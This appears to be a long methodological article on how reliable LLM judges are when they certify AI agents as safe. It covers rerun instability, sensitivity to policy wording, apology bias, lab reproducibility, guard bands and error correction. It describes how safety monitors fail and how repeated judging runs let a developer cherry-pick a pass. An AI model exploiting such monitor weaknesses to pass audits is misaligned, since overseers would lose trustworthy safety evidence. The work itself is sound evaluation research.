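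Ayyagari used two Sonnet models to compare the effect of changing versions with the noise from rerunning one version. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings match, with 1 meaning the same order. On Arena-Hard, two runs of the same model had an average tau of 0.90 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.92 for Sonnet 4.6. The two versions' rankings had a tau of 0.78, with about 5 of 45 pairs of chatbots in opposite order. Pinning the version prevents the larger differences between versions but not the smaller ones between runs. The newer model was more stable on Arena-Hard but less stable on MT-Bench, so which version is more stable depends on the task.

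Several features of the study limit what a certifier can conclude from it. Ayyagari didn't prevent the platform from returning stored answers to repeated requests. Stored answers would make a judge look more stable than it is, and may explain part of Haiku's low rate. Gemini ran with the smallest reasoning budget the platform allows, which could have made it more or less stable. Comparing two good answers probably produces more near-ties than asking whether an agent leaked data. The three safety judges in *AURA-Eval* had flip rates of 0.8% to 4%, by the conversion above, but on only 84 records.

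### When a program can't read the verdict

A verdict can also change between runs when the program that reads the judge's answer fails. In one of Ayyagari's pilot tests, the program could not read about 24% of Gemini's answers. Gemini had often repeated itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit, so the text ended before the verdict. The small reasoning budget probably contributed.

Ayyagari fixed this with structured output, in which the service makes the judge fill in separate fields for its explanation and verdict. After that, at least 99.8% of verdicts were readable for every judge and benchmark. The explanation still came first, so the judge could reason before deciding. Forcing a format can change how a model reasons, but verdicts had also changed between runs in the pilot tests without it.

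Unreadable answers sometimes cluster on a few questions. Zhu lost 30 of 210 answers because they were unreadable, all from three of the 15 science questions, including every answer to two of them. In an agent audit, the judge might give unreadable answers mostly on the longest trajectories, which could also have the most chances for harm.

How a program handles a failed call to the judge matters as much as how often calls fail. The script in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) counted failed calls as "safe", which could make a model look safer than it was. The script didn't save the number of errors, so nobody can tell how much this affected the results.

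Such a rule can also create instability. Suppose a judge would always call a certain trajectory unsafe, but its answer is unreadable in 10% of runs. A program that counts unreadable answers as safe would report a verdict probability of 0.9 and a flip rate of 18%. An auditor would take the item for a close call, even though the judge's verdict never changed. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) sensibly includes reading failures and the program's fallback rule among the things to measure about a judge. The simplest way to do this is to record three outcomes, "safe", "unsafe" and "unreadable", and to calculate the flip rate with and without the unreadable ones.

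### Steady verdicts with changing reasons

A judge can return the same verdict every time but give different reasons for it. Shergadwala tested this with two made-up human resources tools, one that wrote performance reviews and one that wrote career statements. Four models produced 320 texts, then judged each text 90 times at temperature 0 by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether the review had at most 200 words. They had to justify each answer before giving it.

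Average verdict agreement was above 99% for every group of questions. To measure how consistent the reasons were, Shergadwala extracted the key part of each justification, such as a number or a quotation, and grouped the runs where it matched. Reasoning stability is the share of runs in the largest group.

| Question | Reasoning stability |
|---|---|
| Does the review have at most 200 words? | 19% |
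| Is the career statement action-oriented? | 35% |
| Does the review avoid corporate jargon? | 76% |
| Does the review include at least two project examples? | 96% |

The judges reached the same verdict on length but reported different word counts, such as 185 in one run and 192 in another. They were much more consistent when they could quote a specific phrase from the text. Shergadwala calls steady verdicts with unsteady reasons the "Stability Trap". An auditor can tell something is wrong when verdicts change between runs, but a stable verdict with an invented count puts a false statement in the audit record without any warning.

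Some of the low scores are less worrying than they look. Shergadwala's grouping rule was so strict that a judge that counted 155 words in one run and 156 in another would be treated as having changed its reasoning. An action-oriented statement may contain ten suitable verbs, and a judge that cites a different one each time isn't necessarily wrong. The study also didn't check the verdicts against correct answers, so it shows that the reasons were unreliable but not how many of the verdicts were unreliable.

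The risk of a wrong verdict depends on how close a case is to the limit. Suppose a policy forbids the refund agent from opening more than five customer files. If the agent opened forty, a judge that counts 38, 40 and 43 in three runs will reach the right verdict each time. If the agent opened six and the judge counts five, the verdict will be wrong, and a rerun may repeat the error. Shergadwala recommends using ordinary code for anything it can check, such as a count, and keeping judges for questions of meaning.

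Norman and colleagues found another kind of consistent error. When Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B compared two answers, their test-retest reliability was above 0.95, but the order of the answers affected their choices. Both models favored one position, deviating from an even split by more than 10 percentage points.

### What a stability report should contain

Ayyagari proposes at least five reruns for any published result, as a compromise with cost. Five is a small sample for a single trajectory. If a verdict never appears in five runs, the judge could still have up to about a 45% chance of returning it, at the 95% confidence level. If the judge flags a trajectory 10% of the time, five runs will all agree in 59% of cases, and ten runs will all agree in 35%. Weng and colleagues recommend six reruns when the results for individual trajectories matter most.

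In the invented example, ten runs would take 10,000 judging requests. If that is too many, a certifier could rerun a random sample of the trajectories. Rerunning only the flagged ones would bias the result, as described earlier.

A useful report would contain:

- **The judge and the runs.** Give the complete pin described earlier, the dates, the number of runs per trajectory, and whether the service could have returned stored answers. Yorke's label-only judge was far steadier than the same model with reasoning, so the reruns must use exactly the prompt and settings behind the certificate.
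- **The flagged total from every run.** If some totals are 20 or below and others are above 20, the certificate depends on which run the certifier used.
- **The flip rate, with an uncertainty range.** Ten runs on 1,000 trajectories give 45,000 pairs, but pairs from the same trajectory are not independent. The certifier should therefore resample whole trajectories, as Yorke did with prompts. In the invented example, this gives a range of about 0.6% to 1.4%.
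- **The waver share and a list of the wavering trajectories.** Show the votes for each one, such as 7 of 10, so that people can read these trajectories and decide whether the policy is unclear or the judge is erratic. The list would have about 20 entries in the invented example.
- **Kappa for single runs, with the share of trajectories flagged.** Include the number of alarms that vanish on an average rerun, which is easier to understand than any coefficient. If the report uses omega, it should state how many runs the figure combines.
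- **Unreadable answers.** Give their number in each run, the trajectories affected, and the rule for counting them.
- **Sensitivity and specificity on the reference set.** Report these separately from stability.
- **The full grid of verdicts.** Ayyagari recommends publishing the results of every run, which lets readers calculate any measure that the report leaves out.

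## What changes with the wording, the judge or the laboratory

Suppose a second certifier checks the refund agent's certificate using the same 1,000 trajectories, but with its own wording of the policy and a different judge. Each judge could repeat its own verdicts exactly on every rerun, and the two certifiers' totals could still differ. Reruns can't reveal this difference because each certifier reuses the same wording and judge.

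### Rewording the policy

Weng and colleagues measured the effect of changing only the policy's wording. They used 300 trajectories from ASSEBench and 200 from R-Judge, another public collection of agent records. Their policy lists six kinds of unsafe behaviour, such as sharing a user's data without authorisation. A language model rewrote the policy in several ways, three of which should leave the meaning unchanged. The first changes the grammar, for example from active to passive. The second swaps synonyms, so that "must not" becomes "is prohibited from". The third puts exceptions first, so that a ban on sharing private information without authorisation becomes a permission to share it with authorisation, followed by the ban.

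Three people compared each rewrite with the original on six points: the strength of the obligation, the behaviour it covers, the exceptions, who must justify an action, what to conclude when the evidence is unclear, and how serious a risk has to be. A rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three found all six points unchanged. On the first attempt, 97% passed, and the team regenerated the rest until they passed.

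The researchers then subtracted the rerun noise, which they measured with three identical runs at temperature 0:

excess flip rate = share of verdicts that change under a rewrite − flip rate of identical reruns

| Judge | Flip rate of identical reruns | Excess, all equivalent rewrites | Excess, moved exceptions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% |
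| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% |

GPT-5.4-mini changed 7% to 9% of its verdicts under each rewrite, but nearly all of that was noise. Without subtracting that noise, it would look like the judge most sensitive to wording. Claude Haiku was the steadiest judge on reruns, but moving the exceptions changed another 6.4% of its verdicts. A certifier who chose a judge by its flip rate on reruns would probably pick Claude Haiku and miss this effect.

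In one ASSEBench trajectory, an agent republished copyrighted public-health material, and both human labels were "safe". DeepSeek also labeled it safe in all three reruns and after a change to the policy's grammar. But it labeled the trajectory unsafe, citing the copyright, when some of the policy's words were replaced with synonyms or its exceptions were moved.

The subtraction probably removes slightly too much, because the researchers take the majority of the three reruns as a trajectory's original verdict, and a majority varies less than a single run. If the judge flags a trajectory 10% of the time, a single run disagrees with a majority of three 12% of the time, whereas two single runs disagree 18% of the time, as calculated earlier. This may explain some of the negative figures, and the true effect of wording could be a little larger than the table shows.

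Even irrelevant additions to the policy can change verdicts. When the researchers added a version number and review notes, between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts changed, mostly from safe to unsafe. These figures include random variation between reruns, but 16 of GPT-5.4-mini's 21 changes were from safe to unsafe, and random changes would rarely be so lopsided.

The sample had far more unsafe and ambiguous trajectories than an ordinary audit would, so a certifier can't apply these percentages to 1,000 routine runs. But even a much smaller effect would matter. If the second certifier's wording led its judge to flag 10 of the 970 trajectories that the first judge never flagged, the expected number of flags would rise from 20 to 30.

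### Making the policy stricter

Rewording the policy would not affect a judge that ignored it, so Weng and colleagues also changed the policy's meaning. They used a strict and a lenient version that cover the same six kinds of behaviour. The strict version uses "must not" and instructs the judge to answer "unsafe" when in doubt. The lenient version uses "should avoid" and favours "safe" in borderline cases.

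Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed 32% of Claude Haiku's verdicts, 71% of DeepSeek's and 59% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Across all five judges, 515 of the 516 changes went from unsafe to safe, as they should, so the judges do respond to what a policy means.

In the paper's own figures, a change in strictness had several times the effect of any equivalent rewrite. These figures don't fit well with its conclusion that judges react to meaningful and meaningless changes "with comparable strength". A bigger worry is that the four smaller judges changed between 30% and 68% of their verdicts between the strict and lenient policies on trajectories where ASSEBench's strict and lenient human labels agree. A judge should give the same verdict under both policies on these trajectories, which make up about 90% of the benchmark. The paper's two policies may have differed more than the instructions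 ASSEBench's annotators followed, but the choice between two reasonable-sounding policies could still easily decide whether an agent passes.

### The Policy Invariance Score and the Judge Card

The researchers combine their tests into a Policy Invariance Score, which runs from 0 to 1:

score = 1 − 5 × [0.4Δ + 0.3(1 − *R*) + 0.3*U*], or 0 if this is negative

Δ is the excess flip rate for equivalent rewrites, with negative values counted as 0. *R* is the share of strict-to-lenient changes that go in the expected direction. *U* is the share of a judge's flips that are "unreasonable", meaning that an equivalent rewrite changed the verdict on a clear trajectory. A trajectory is clear if its strict and lenient human labels agree.

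For DeepSeek, Δ is 0.035, *R* is 1 and *U* is 0.43. The score is 1 − 5 × (0.014 + 0 + 0.129), which the paper reports as 0.28 and labels "unreliable". *U* accounts for about 90% of the deduction.

The weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 are arbitrary. Weng and colleagues say the weights reflect their own view of how serious each failure is, and they chose the multiplier of 5 so that the worst result would land near zero. When they tried 2,000 random sets of weights, GPT-5.4-mini came first among the four smaller judges almost every time.

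A bigger problem is that *U* includes ordinary rerun noise. Equivalent rewrites changed no more of GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts than identical reruns did, but 31% of its flips still counted as unreasonable. It therefore scored 0.54, labelled "fragile", compared with 0.70 for GPT-5.4-mini. If GPT-5.6 Sol's flips had fallen at random, 40% would have counted as unreasonable, because two thirds of the ASSEBench trajectories in its test were clear and three of the five main rewrites were equivalent. The 31% is therefore not evidence that wording affects this judge, although it shows that some of its verdicts on clear trajectories are unstable. GPT-5.4-mini also had an easier test, because only half of its ASSEBench trajectories were clear and random flips would have given it a *U* of 30%.

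The score was hard to reproduce. When the researchers later collected new data, again with three reruns, DeepSeek's score rose from 0.28 to 0.48. They note that the hosted models may have changed in the meantime. The ranking of judges also depended on the policy. Of the four smaller judges, GPT-5.4-mini had the smallest excess flip rate under the first policy (1.1%) and the largest under a second (6.1%). A certifier therefore has to measure a judge's score under the policy that will be used, rather than take it from a published table.

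The Judge Card, a reporting form that the paper proposes, is more useful than the score. It records the model snapshot, audit date, policy, settings, number of reruns, rerun flip rate and the result of each test, so a reader who disagrees with the score's weights can ignore them. The card also shows how unreadable answers affect the score. Gemini scores 0.41 if they are left out and 0.03 if each one counts as a flip.

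### Changing the judge

Replacing the judge can change more verdicts than rewording the policy. When Weng and colleagues gave the four smaller judges the same trajectories and policy, GPT-5.4-mini agreed with Claude Haiku on 88% of verdicts but with Gemini on 63%.

Judges agree much more when the question is narrow. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tested whether 15 computer-operating agents leaked private information in 117 scenarios each. Rescoring every output with a judge from a different model family gave the same leak verdict in 99.8% of scenarios and did not change the ranking of agents. The scoring also used a program that searches for the private items, which limits how much a new judge can change. It is also much easier to tell whether a particular item appears in an output than whether an agent behaved safely.

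Judges can agree with one another and still be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four specialised safety judges with human labels on 100 kinds of harmful request. On several kinds, the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong. Averaging their scores didn't correct these errors.

A panel of judges might reduce the effect of wording. In the policy experiment, different judges changed their verdicts on mostly different trajectories, so a majority vote would cancel many of these changes.

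### Superficial features and unfamiliar text

A judge that does well on one agent's trajectories may do badly on another's because the text looks different. *Safer or Luckier?* tested this with 11 judges, all now old, that compared the safety of two chatbot answers. In one test, the two answers were identical except for a harmless addition to one of them, such as an apology at the start or an offer of further help at the end, so the right verdict was always a tie.

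The apology had the largest effect. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the apologetic version's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 97 percentage points, even though the rest of the answer was just as harmful. With GPT-4o mini the gap was 76 points, and that judge's votes hardly changed between reruns.

Judges also differed in the direction of their bias. The apology shifted Command R's judgments by 49 points against the text containing it, but had almost no effect on those of the larger Command R Plus. Two laboratories with different judges could therefore make opposite errors on the same text. Judges that agreed more with human annotators were not reliably more resistant to these features, so a good validation result doesn't rule out bias.

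The effects were smaller in a more realistic test, where the judges compared answers from two different chatbots. Adding an apology to one chatbot's answers moved its win rate by at most 15 points, and changing the order of the answers moved it by up to 29. Panels of judges were still affected, but less. None of these judges read agent trajectories, so a certifier should treat the results as a reason to test its own judge, for example by adding a polite closing message to some stored trajectories and checking whether the verdicts change.

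*A Coin Flip for Safety*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, looked at larger differences in the text. It argues that developers check safety judges on fairly ordinary outputs, and researchers then use them on the stranger outputs that adversarial tests produce. The study collected 6,642 human labels on responses from four open-weight chatbots and used them to build a set of 2,746 responses, half harmful and half harmless, on which guessing would score 50%.

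On average, the four judges scored only slightly better than guessing, and their scores depended on which chatbot had written the response. For undisguised harmful requests, one judge's accuracy ranged from 45% on responses from a small Llama model to 58% on those from a larger Gemma model.

People labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the easy refusals, so these figures don't measure the judges' accuracy in ordinary use. The paper is also inconsistent about how many of those flags were correct. It lists 1,437 harmful responses and 5,205 harmless ones, but gives the harmful share as 78%. The selection matters less for a certifier, who counts only flagged trajectories. The study is a good reason to have people check a sample of flags from the agent under test before relying on accuracy figures from other material.

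### The third joint testing exercise

An international network of government AI safety institutes has run joint tests since November 2024. According to UK AISI, the third exercise, which tested agents, was the network's largest at the time. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led those on cybersecurity.

In Singapore's part, the other institutes translated tasks and labelled the results in their own languages. Singapore ran the main tests on its own platform, wrote the annotation guides and led the analysis. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) rates Kenya's independence in the exercise as minimal. Kenya wrote ten new tasks and analysed results, but there is no record of it running models itself. We can therefore learn a lot from the exercise about how people and judges read the same trajectories, but much less about whether a second laboratory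 would have obtained similar ones.

The disagreement rates given earlier, 23% and 28%, are averages, and the rates differ widely between languages. The full report from UK AISI and its partners gives ranges of 15% to 36% for one judge and 23% to 41% for the other, with the highest rates generally in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In Mandarin Chinese, both judges were stricter than people, which was not the case in most other languages. A certifier who has checked a judge only in English knows little about the errors it would make on an agent that serves customers in Hindi.

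Some disagreements came from the rules, such as when an agent started a harmful task and then paused to ask the user a question. Human annotators failed these runs for partial compliance, while some judges passed them because the agent had not finished the task. Other disagreements came from mistakes. One judge noted that the agent had started the task but still classified the run as an outright refusal.

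The original prompt asked the judge to decide whether each task was malicious, which the testers already knew. France removed that question and added one about failed tool calls, but it tested the new prompt on a different agent model, so the effect of the prompt can't be separated from the effect of the model. Korea varied the agent's temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with five runs at each setting, and found no significant difference in pass rates with either judge. In another test, a large model did worse than its smaller version on fraud tasks. Korea suggested that the judge might have mislabelled some runs, but did not establish the cause.

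The cybersecurity part had more independent runs. The UK, Australia and the EU AI Office each tested agents, after running a shared baseline to check that their set-ups matched. Removing a tool or changing the agent's prompt had no significant effect on success. Raising the temperature reduced the success of one of the two models, which was Model F according to the UK AISI summary but Model E according to the full report.

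### Two laboratories build the same test

Institutes in Singapore and Korea later ran a better test of reproducibility, which Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) describe in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*. They agreed on 12 scenarios, the scoring criteria, three agent models and one judge model. Each institute then built its own testing software and ran every agent ten times on every scenario. The scenarios were ordinary office tasks with no attacker, such as processing a refund without revealing the customer's internal risk rating.

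| Scenarios | Agent | Fully safe runs: Singapore | Fully safe runs: Korea | Fully safe and correct: Singapore | Fully safe and correct: Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's six | A | 52% | 57% | 17% | 15% |
| Singapore's six | B | 100% | 98% | 58% | 35% |
| Singapore's six | C | 55% | 48% | 23% | 27% |
| Korea's six | A | 46% | 40% | 21% | 20% |
| Korea's six | B | 60% | 53% | 36% | 32% |
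| Korea's six | C | 37% | 38% | 19% | 18% |

Baek and colleagues conclude from these differences that results are hard to reproduce with separately built software, but the safety results in the table are more encouraging. The safety figures never differ by more than 8 points. Each percentage comes from 50 to 60 runs, so two laboratories with identical software could differ by up to about 18 points by chance. The one large gap is agent B's result on Singapore's scenarios, 58% against 35%. Nearly all of those runs were safe in both laboratories, so the gap comes from how often the agent completed the task correctly.

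Laboratories can report similar percentages even when they tested different things. Singapore excluded 17 of its 180 runs of Korea's scenarios because the agent didn't finish within the limit, while Korea excluded none. Both laboratories marked a safety criterion "not applicable" if the agent never reached the relevant step. That label applied to at most 3% of criteria in Singapore's results but up to 19% in Korea's. An agent that fails before it can send an email can't leak anything in that email, so laboratories need to report the number of untested criteria alongside the safety rate.

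People also checked the judge on about a tenth of the trajectories. They agreed with it on 99.3% of criteria in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's. Even for whole trajectories, agreement in Singapore's runs was about 92%, compared with 72% to 77% in the third joint exercise. The narrower criteria are a likely reason. For instance, the judge had to decide whether any email disclosed an API key, rather than sensitive information in general. The judge model was also different, so the improvement can't all be credited to the criteria.

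### When people disagree too

Many of these disagreements may come from unclear policies rather than from the automated judges, and human raters disagree too. In the third joint exercise, annotators sometimes gave opposite verdicts on the same trajectory, and some answered "not applicable" much more readily than others. They also debated whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. The UK AISI report doesn't give a rate of disagreement between human annotators, so readers can't tell how much of the 23% and 28% disagreement would also have occurred with a second human annotator.

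In one case from the Singapore and Korea study, the judge and the human reviewer gave different but defensible answers. An agent had to summarise software issues without revealing secrets, but it read only the issue titles. The judge passed the agent because it had disclosed nothing, while the reviewer chose "not applicable" because it had never seen the secrets. One more sentence in the policy would settle which answer applies.

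Unclear cases don't explain the effect of rewording, however. If they did, the excess flips would occur mainly on ambiguous trajectories. Weng and colleagues found nearly as many on clear ones:

| Judge | Excess flips, clear trajectories | Excess flips, ambiguous trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2.7% | 3.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.7% | 3.3% |

Human error can't cause these flips either, because the experiment compares each judge with itself. Such errors could affect only which trajectories count as clear.

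Two people should independently label each wavering trajectory listed in a stability report. If they disagree on 8 of the 20 close-call items in the invented example, the certifier should clarify the policy on those 8 before anyone counts them. If the judge still gives split verdicts on the other 12, where the two people agree, the problem is probably the judge. The certifier can then run the judge on all 1,000 trajectories with several equivalent wordings of the policy and publish the number flagged under each.

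## How judge error changes a pass or fail decision

In the invented example, the judge always flags 10 of the 1,000 trajectories and flags each of the 20 close-call items half the time. It therefore flags 20 trajectories on average, which is the pass mark, and the agent's certificate depends on a single run.

### How often the agent passes

Each close-call item adds *p*(1 − *p*), or 0.25, to the variance of the flagged total. Twenty of them give a variance of 5.0 and a standard deviation of 2.24. The agent passes if the judge flags at most 10 of the 20. The judge flags exactly 10 in 17.6% of runs, and the other 82.4% split evenly between higher and lower counts. The agent therefore passes in about 59% of runs (41.2% + 17.6%).

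Averaging the totals of several runs wouldn't make the decision reliable, because the expected total equals the pass mark. With five runs, the standard deviation of the average falls to 1.0, but the average is still 20 or less only 54% of the time. Averaging helps when the expected total is further from the pass mark. If the judge always flagged 7 trajectories instead of 10, the agent would pass in 94% of single runs and 99.9% of five-run averages.

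### Repeated attempts

Suppose the developer may run the judge three times and submit the best result. The agent then fails only if all three totals exceed 20, which has a probability of 0.412³, or about 7%, so its chance of passing rises from 59% to 93%.

Repeated attempts make the pass or fail decision less reliable, and this effect is larger when the agent is worse. The last column below assumes that the judge always flags 13 trajectories, so the expected total is 23.

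| Attempts allowed | Chance of passing, expected total 20 | Chance of passing, expected total 23 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 13% |
| 3 | 93% | 35% |
| 5 | 99% | 51% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 76% |

A developer can do this without meaning to deceive anyone. After a failed run, people naturally look for a fault in the set-up, fix something small and run the judge again. Few people look as hard for faults after a pass. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, lists cherry-picking favourable evaluation results among the things an audit can detect even below its "high assurance" level. The auditor would need a record of every run to detect it.

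It is easier to prevent the problem by fixing the number of runs and the rule for combining them before the first run. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of how scores change when a new judge replaces an old one, is a useful example. Before each stage, the researchers froze their prompts, settings and analysis code and recorded a hash of them. They also published 17 later amendments, so readers can see where the plan changed.

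### More reruns or more trajectories

The 59% applies to these 1,000 trajectories. A customer cares more about what the agent will do next month, and another 1,000 runs of the same agent would contain a different number of clear and close cases. The judge has a 2% chance of flagging a randomly chosen trajectory, so the number of flags in a new set of 1,000 has a variance of 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98, or 19.6, and a standard deviation of 4.43.

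That variance has two parts:

*n* × average of *p*(1 − *p*) + *n* × variance of *p* = 5.0 + 14.6 = 19.6

The first part is rerun noise. The second comes from which trajectories the agent happened to produce, and its variance is the same 0.0146 used earlier to calculate omega. Rerun noise is about a quarter of the total variance, so running the judge an unlimited number of times would reduce the standard deviation only from 4.43 to 3.82.

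| What the certifier does | Judging requests | Standard deviation of the flagged rate |
|---|---|---|
| Judges 1,000 trajectories once | 1,000 | 0.44 percentage points |
| Judges 1,000 trajectories twice | 2,000 | 0.41 |
| Judges 2,000 trajectories once | 2,000 | 0.31 |
| Judges 1,000 trajectories ten times | 10,000 | 0.39 |
| Judges 10,000 trajectories once | 10,000 | 0.14 |

Rerunning the judge therefore can't replace collecting more trajectories. It usually costs less because the agent doesn't have to run again, and it shows which trajectories people should read. But one run on 2,000 trajectories gives a better estimate of the agent's flagged rate than ten runs on the same 1,000.

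Ayyagari found a similar pattern in real data by counting how many of the nine neighbouring pairs in a ranking of ten chatbots were too close to separate. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge on Arena-Hard, the limited number of prompts left six pairs unresolved, and adding rerun noise did not change that count. Rerun noise alone would have left three unresolved. Across seven combinations of judge and benchmark, adding rerun noise never increased the number of unresolved pairs by more than one. The proportions may differ for safety verdicts.

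### Decision rules and guard bands

Testing laboratories also get results close to a limit. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, requires a laboratory that reports "pass" or "fail" to use a decision rule, which is a rule for taking measurement uncertainty into account. The laboratory must agree on the rule with the customer, document it, and consider the risk of a wrong decision.

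ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019) explains how to choose a decision rule. ILAC was the global association of bodies that accredit laboratories. It closed on January 1, 2026, according to a notice on IAF's *GA Resolutions* page, which refers readers to a new body, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated.

The certifier in the invented example uses the rule that ILAC calls simple acceptance, under which a product passes if its measured value is within the limit. When the measured value is exactly on the limit, the chance that the true value is outside it can be as high as 50%.

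The alternative is a guard band, which is a gap between the limit on the true value and a stricter limit on the measured one. A common choice is a gap equal to the expanded uncertainty, which is about two standard deviations. That keeps the risk of wrongly passing a product below 2.5% if the errors are normally distributed.

The right guard band for the agent depends on what the certificate claims. If it claims only that this judge would flag at most 20 of these 1,000 records on an average run, two standard deviations of rerun noise are about 4.5, so the pass mark falls to 15. If it claims that the judge would flag at most 2% of the agent's runs in the long term, two standard deviations are about 8.9, so the pass mark falls to 11. In both cases, an agent exactly on the limit would pass about 2% of the time.

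Setting the pass mark below the limit fails some good agents. An agent with an expected total of 10, half the permitted number, would fail about 30% of the time with a pass mark of 11. Protecting the customer in this way always increases the producer's risk, according to an international guide quoted in ILAC's guidelines. Testing more trajectories reduces the number of good agents that fail because it narrows the guard band relative to the limit. With 10,000 trajectories, the limit is 200 and the pass mark is 172, and an agent that the judge flags 1% of the time would almost always pass.

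ILAC also describes a rule with four results. For the claim about long-term behaviour, it would give a pass for up to 11 flags, a conditional pass for 12 to 20, a conditional fail for 21 to 28 and a fail for 29 or more. Nearly every rerun of the invented example would give one of the two conditional results. These describe the evidence much better than a pass or fail rule, which would grant a certificate in 59% of runs and refuse it in the rest.

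ILAC expects laboratories to agree on the decision rule before they measure, because the same measurement can pass with one guard band and fail with a wider one. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), from UKAS, the United Kingdom's national accreditation body, calls a conformity decision "worthless" if nobody considers uncertainty at any stage. It also states that a laboratory can't issue an accredited pass or fail if the customer asks it to ignore uncertainty.

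UKAS also covers tests in which a person classifies something, such as how much a textile has faded. An uncertainty range for the word "moderate" would be meaningless, so the laboratory checks the examiner on reference samples. The laboratory can then report that the examiner's false-classification rate in a proficiency test is below 0.5%. A judge that reads trajectories is more like this examiner than a thermometer, and its reference set serves the same purpose as the samples.

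### Correcting for false alarms and misses

A guard band for random variation doesn't protect against a judge that makes the same kind of mistake on every run. Suppose a second agent behaves unsafely in 1% of its runs, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, as the old judge did on the reference set described earlier.

Among 1,000 trajectories, an average of 10 are unsafe, and the judge flags 9 of them. It also flags 2% of the 990 safe ones, or 19.8. The expected total is 28.8 flags, a rate of 2.88%, and more than two thirds of them are false alarms. If passing requires at most 20 flags, the agent would pass only about 5% of the time, although its true unsafe rate is 1%, half the 2% limit.

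The general formula, with θ as the true unsafe rate and *f* as the flagged rate, is:

*f* = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Subtracting the false-alarm rate, 1 − specificity, from both sides leaves θ multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). Dividing gives the true rate:

θ = (*f* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The corrected rate here is (0.0288 − 0.02) / 0.88, or 1%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this correction to Rogan and Gladen (1978). Epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

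This judge overstates the unsafe rate for any agent that is unsafe in fewer than about 17% of runs, the point at which its false alarms and misses cancel out. A lenient judge can understate the rate. With 60% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, it would flag 1.9% of runs for an agent that was unsafe in 3% of them. A certifier with a 2% limit would probably pass that agent.

The correction recovers only a rate. It implies that about 20 of the 29 flags are false alarms but doesn't identify which ones.

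### A silent update changes the result

Suppose the provider updates the judge without telling anyone, and the judge's specificity improves from 98% to 99% while the agent stays the same.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe | 1% | 1% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | 98% | 99% |
| Flagged rate | 2.88% | 1.89% |
| Chance of 20 or fewer flags in 1,000 | About 5% | About 66% |
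| Corrected rate using the old specificity | 1% | −0.125% |
| Corrected rate using the new specificity | 1% | 1% |

The expected total falls from 28.8 to 18.9, so a likely fail becomes a likely pass. A developer could sincerely report that the agent had become safer. *Who Drifted* (2026) recommends using a reference set to tell whether the agent or the judge changed, because a change in the agent can't affect the judge's scores on that set.

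The negative rate is a useful warning, since no agent can be unsafe in fewer than 0% of runs. But a certifier won't always get one. If the agent were unsafe in 2% of runs, the updated judge would flag 2.78% of runs, and the old correction would give an estimate of 0.89%, which looks plausible but is less than half the true rate.

Updating the specificity figure is enough to correct the total in this example because only the false-alarm rate changed. A new judge can also rank items differently or fail to tell them apart. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* recommends testing the new judge on a reference set to choose the remedy: recalibrating only if the scores have shifted as a whole, rescoring the old items if their order has changed, and withholding the new judge's results if it can no longer tell good items from bad.

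### The uncertainty in a small reference set

The correction treats 90% and 98% as exact, but they are estimates based on the judge correctly classifying 45 of 50 unsafe trajectories and 147 of 150 safe ones. With three false alarms in 150, the actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be between 0.4% and 5.7%. At 5.7%, a perfectly safe agent would produce more flags than this agent did.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate. Writing Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity, *n* for the number of judged trajectories, and *m₁* and *m₀* for the numbers of unsafe and safe trajectories in the reference set:

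variance = [*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² Sp(1 − Sp)/*m₀* + θ² Se(1 − Se)/*m₁*] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

For the second agent, the standard deviation is 1.42 percentage points, larger than the 1% the certifier is trying to estimate. Uncertainty about specificity accounts for 82% of the variance, the 1,000 judged trajectories for 18%, and uncertainty about sensitivity for almost none. Lee and colleagues' 95% interval, which is adjusted for small samples, runs from 0 to about 3.6%.

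The corrected interval is wide because it reflects the actual uncertainty in the estimate. In the researchers' simulations, with 1,000 judged items and 200 labelled ones, the corrected interval contained the true value about 95% of the time, while an ordinary interval around the uncorrected rate almost never did.

New labels should go mostly to safe trajectories. An approximate rule from the same paper would give this certifier about 15 safe labels for every unsafe one, compared with three for every unsafe one in the reference set. Very small label sets can make the correction useless. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the judge's specificity on a film catalogue was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The study sensibly kept the uncorrected rates as its main result.

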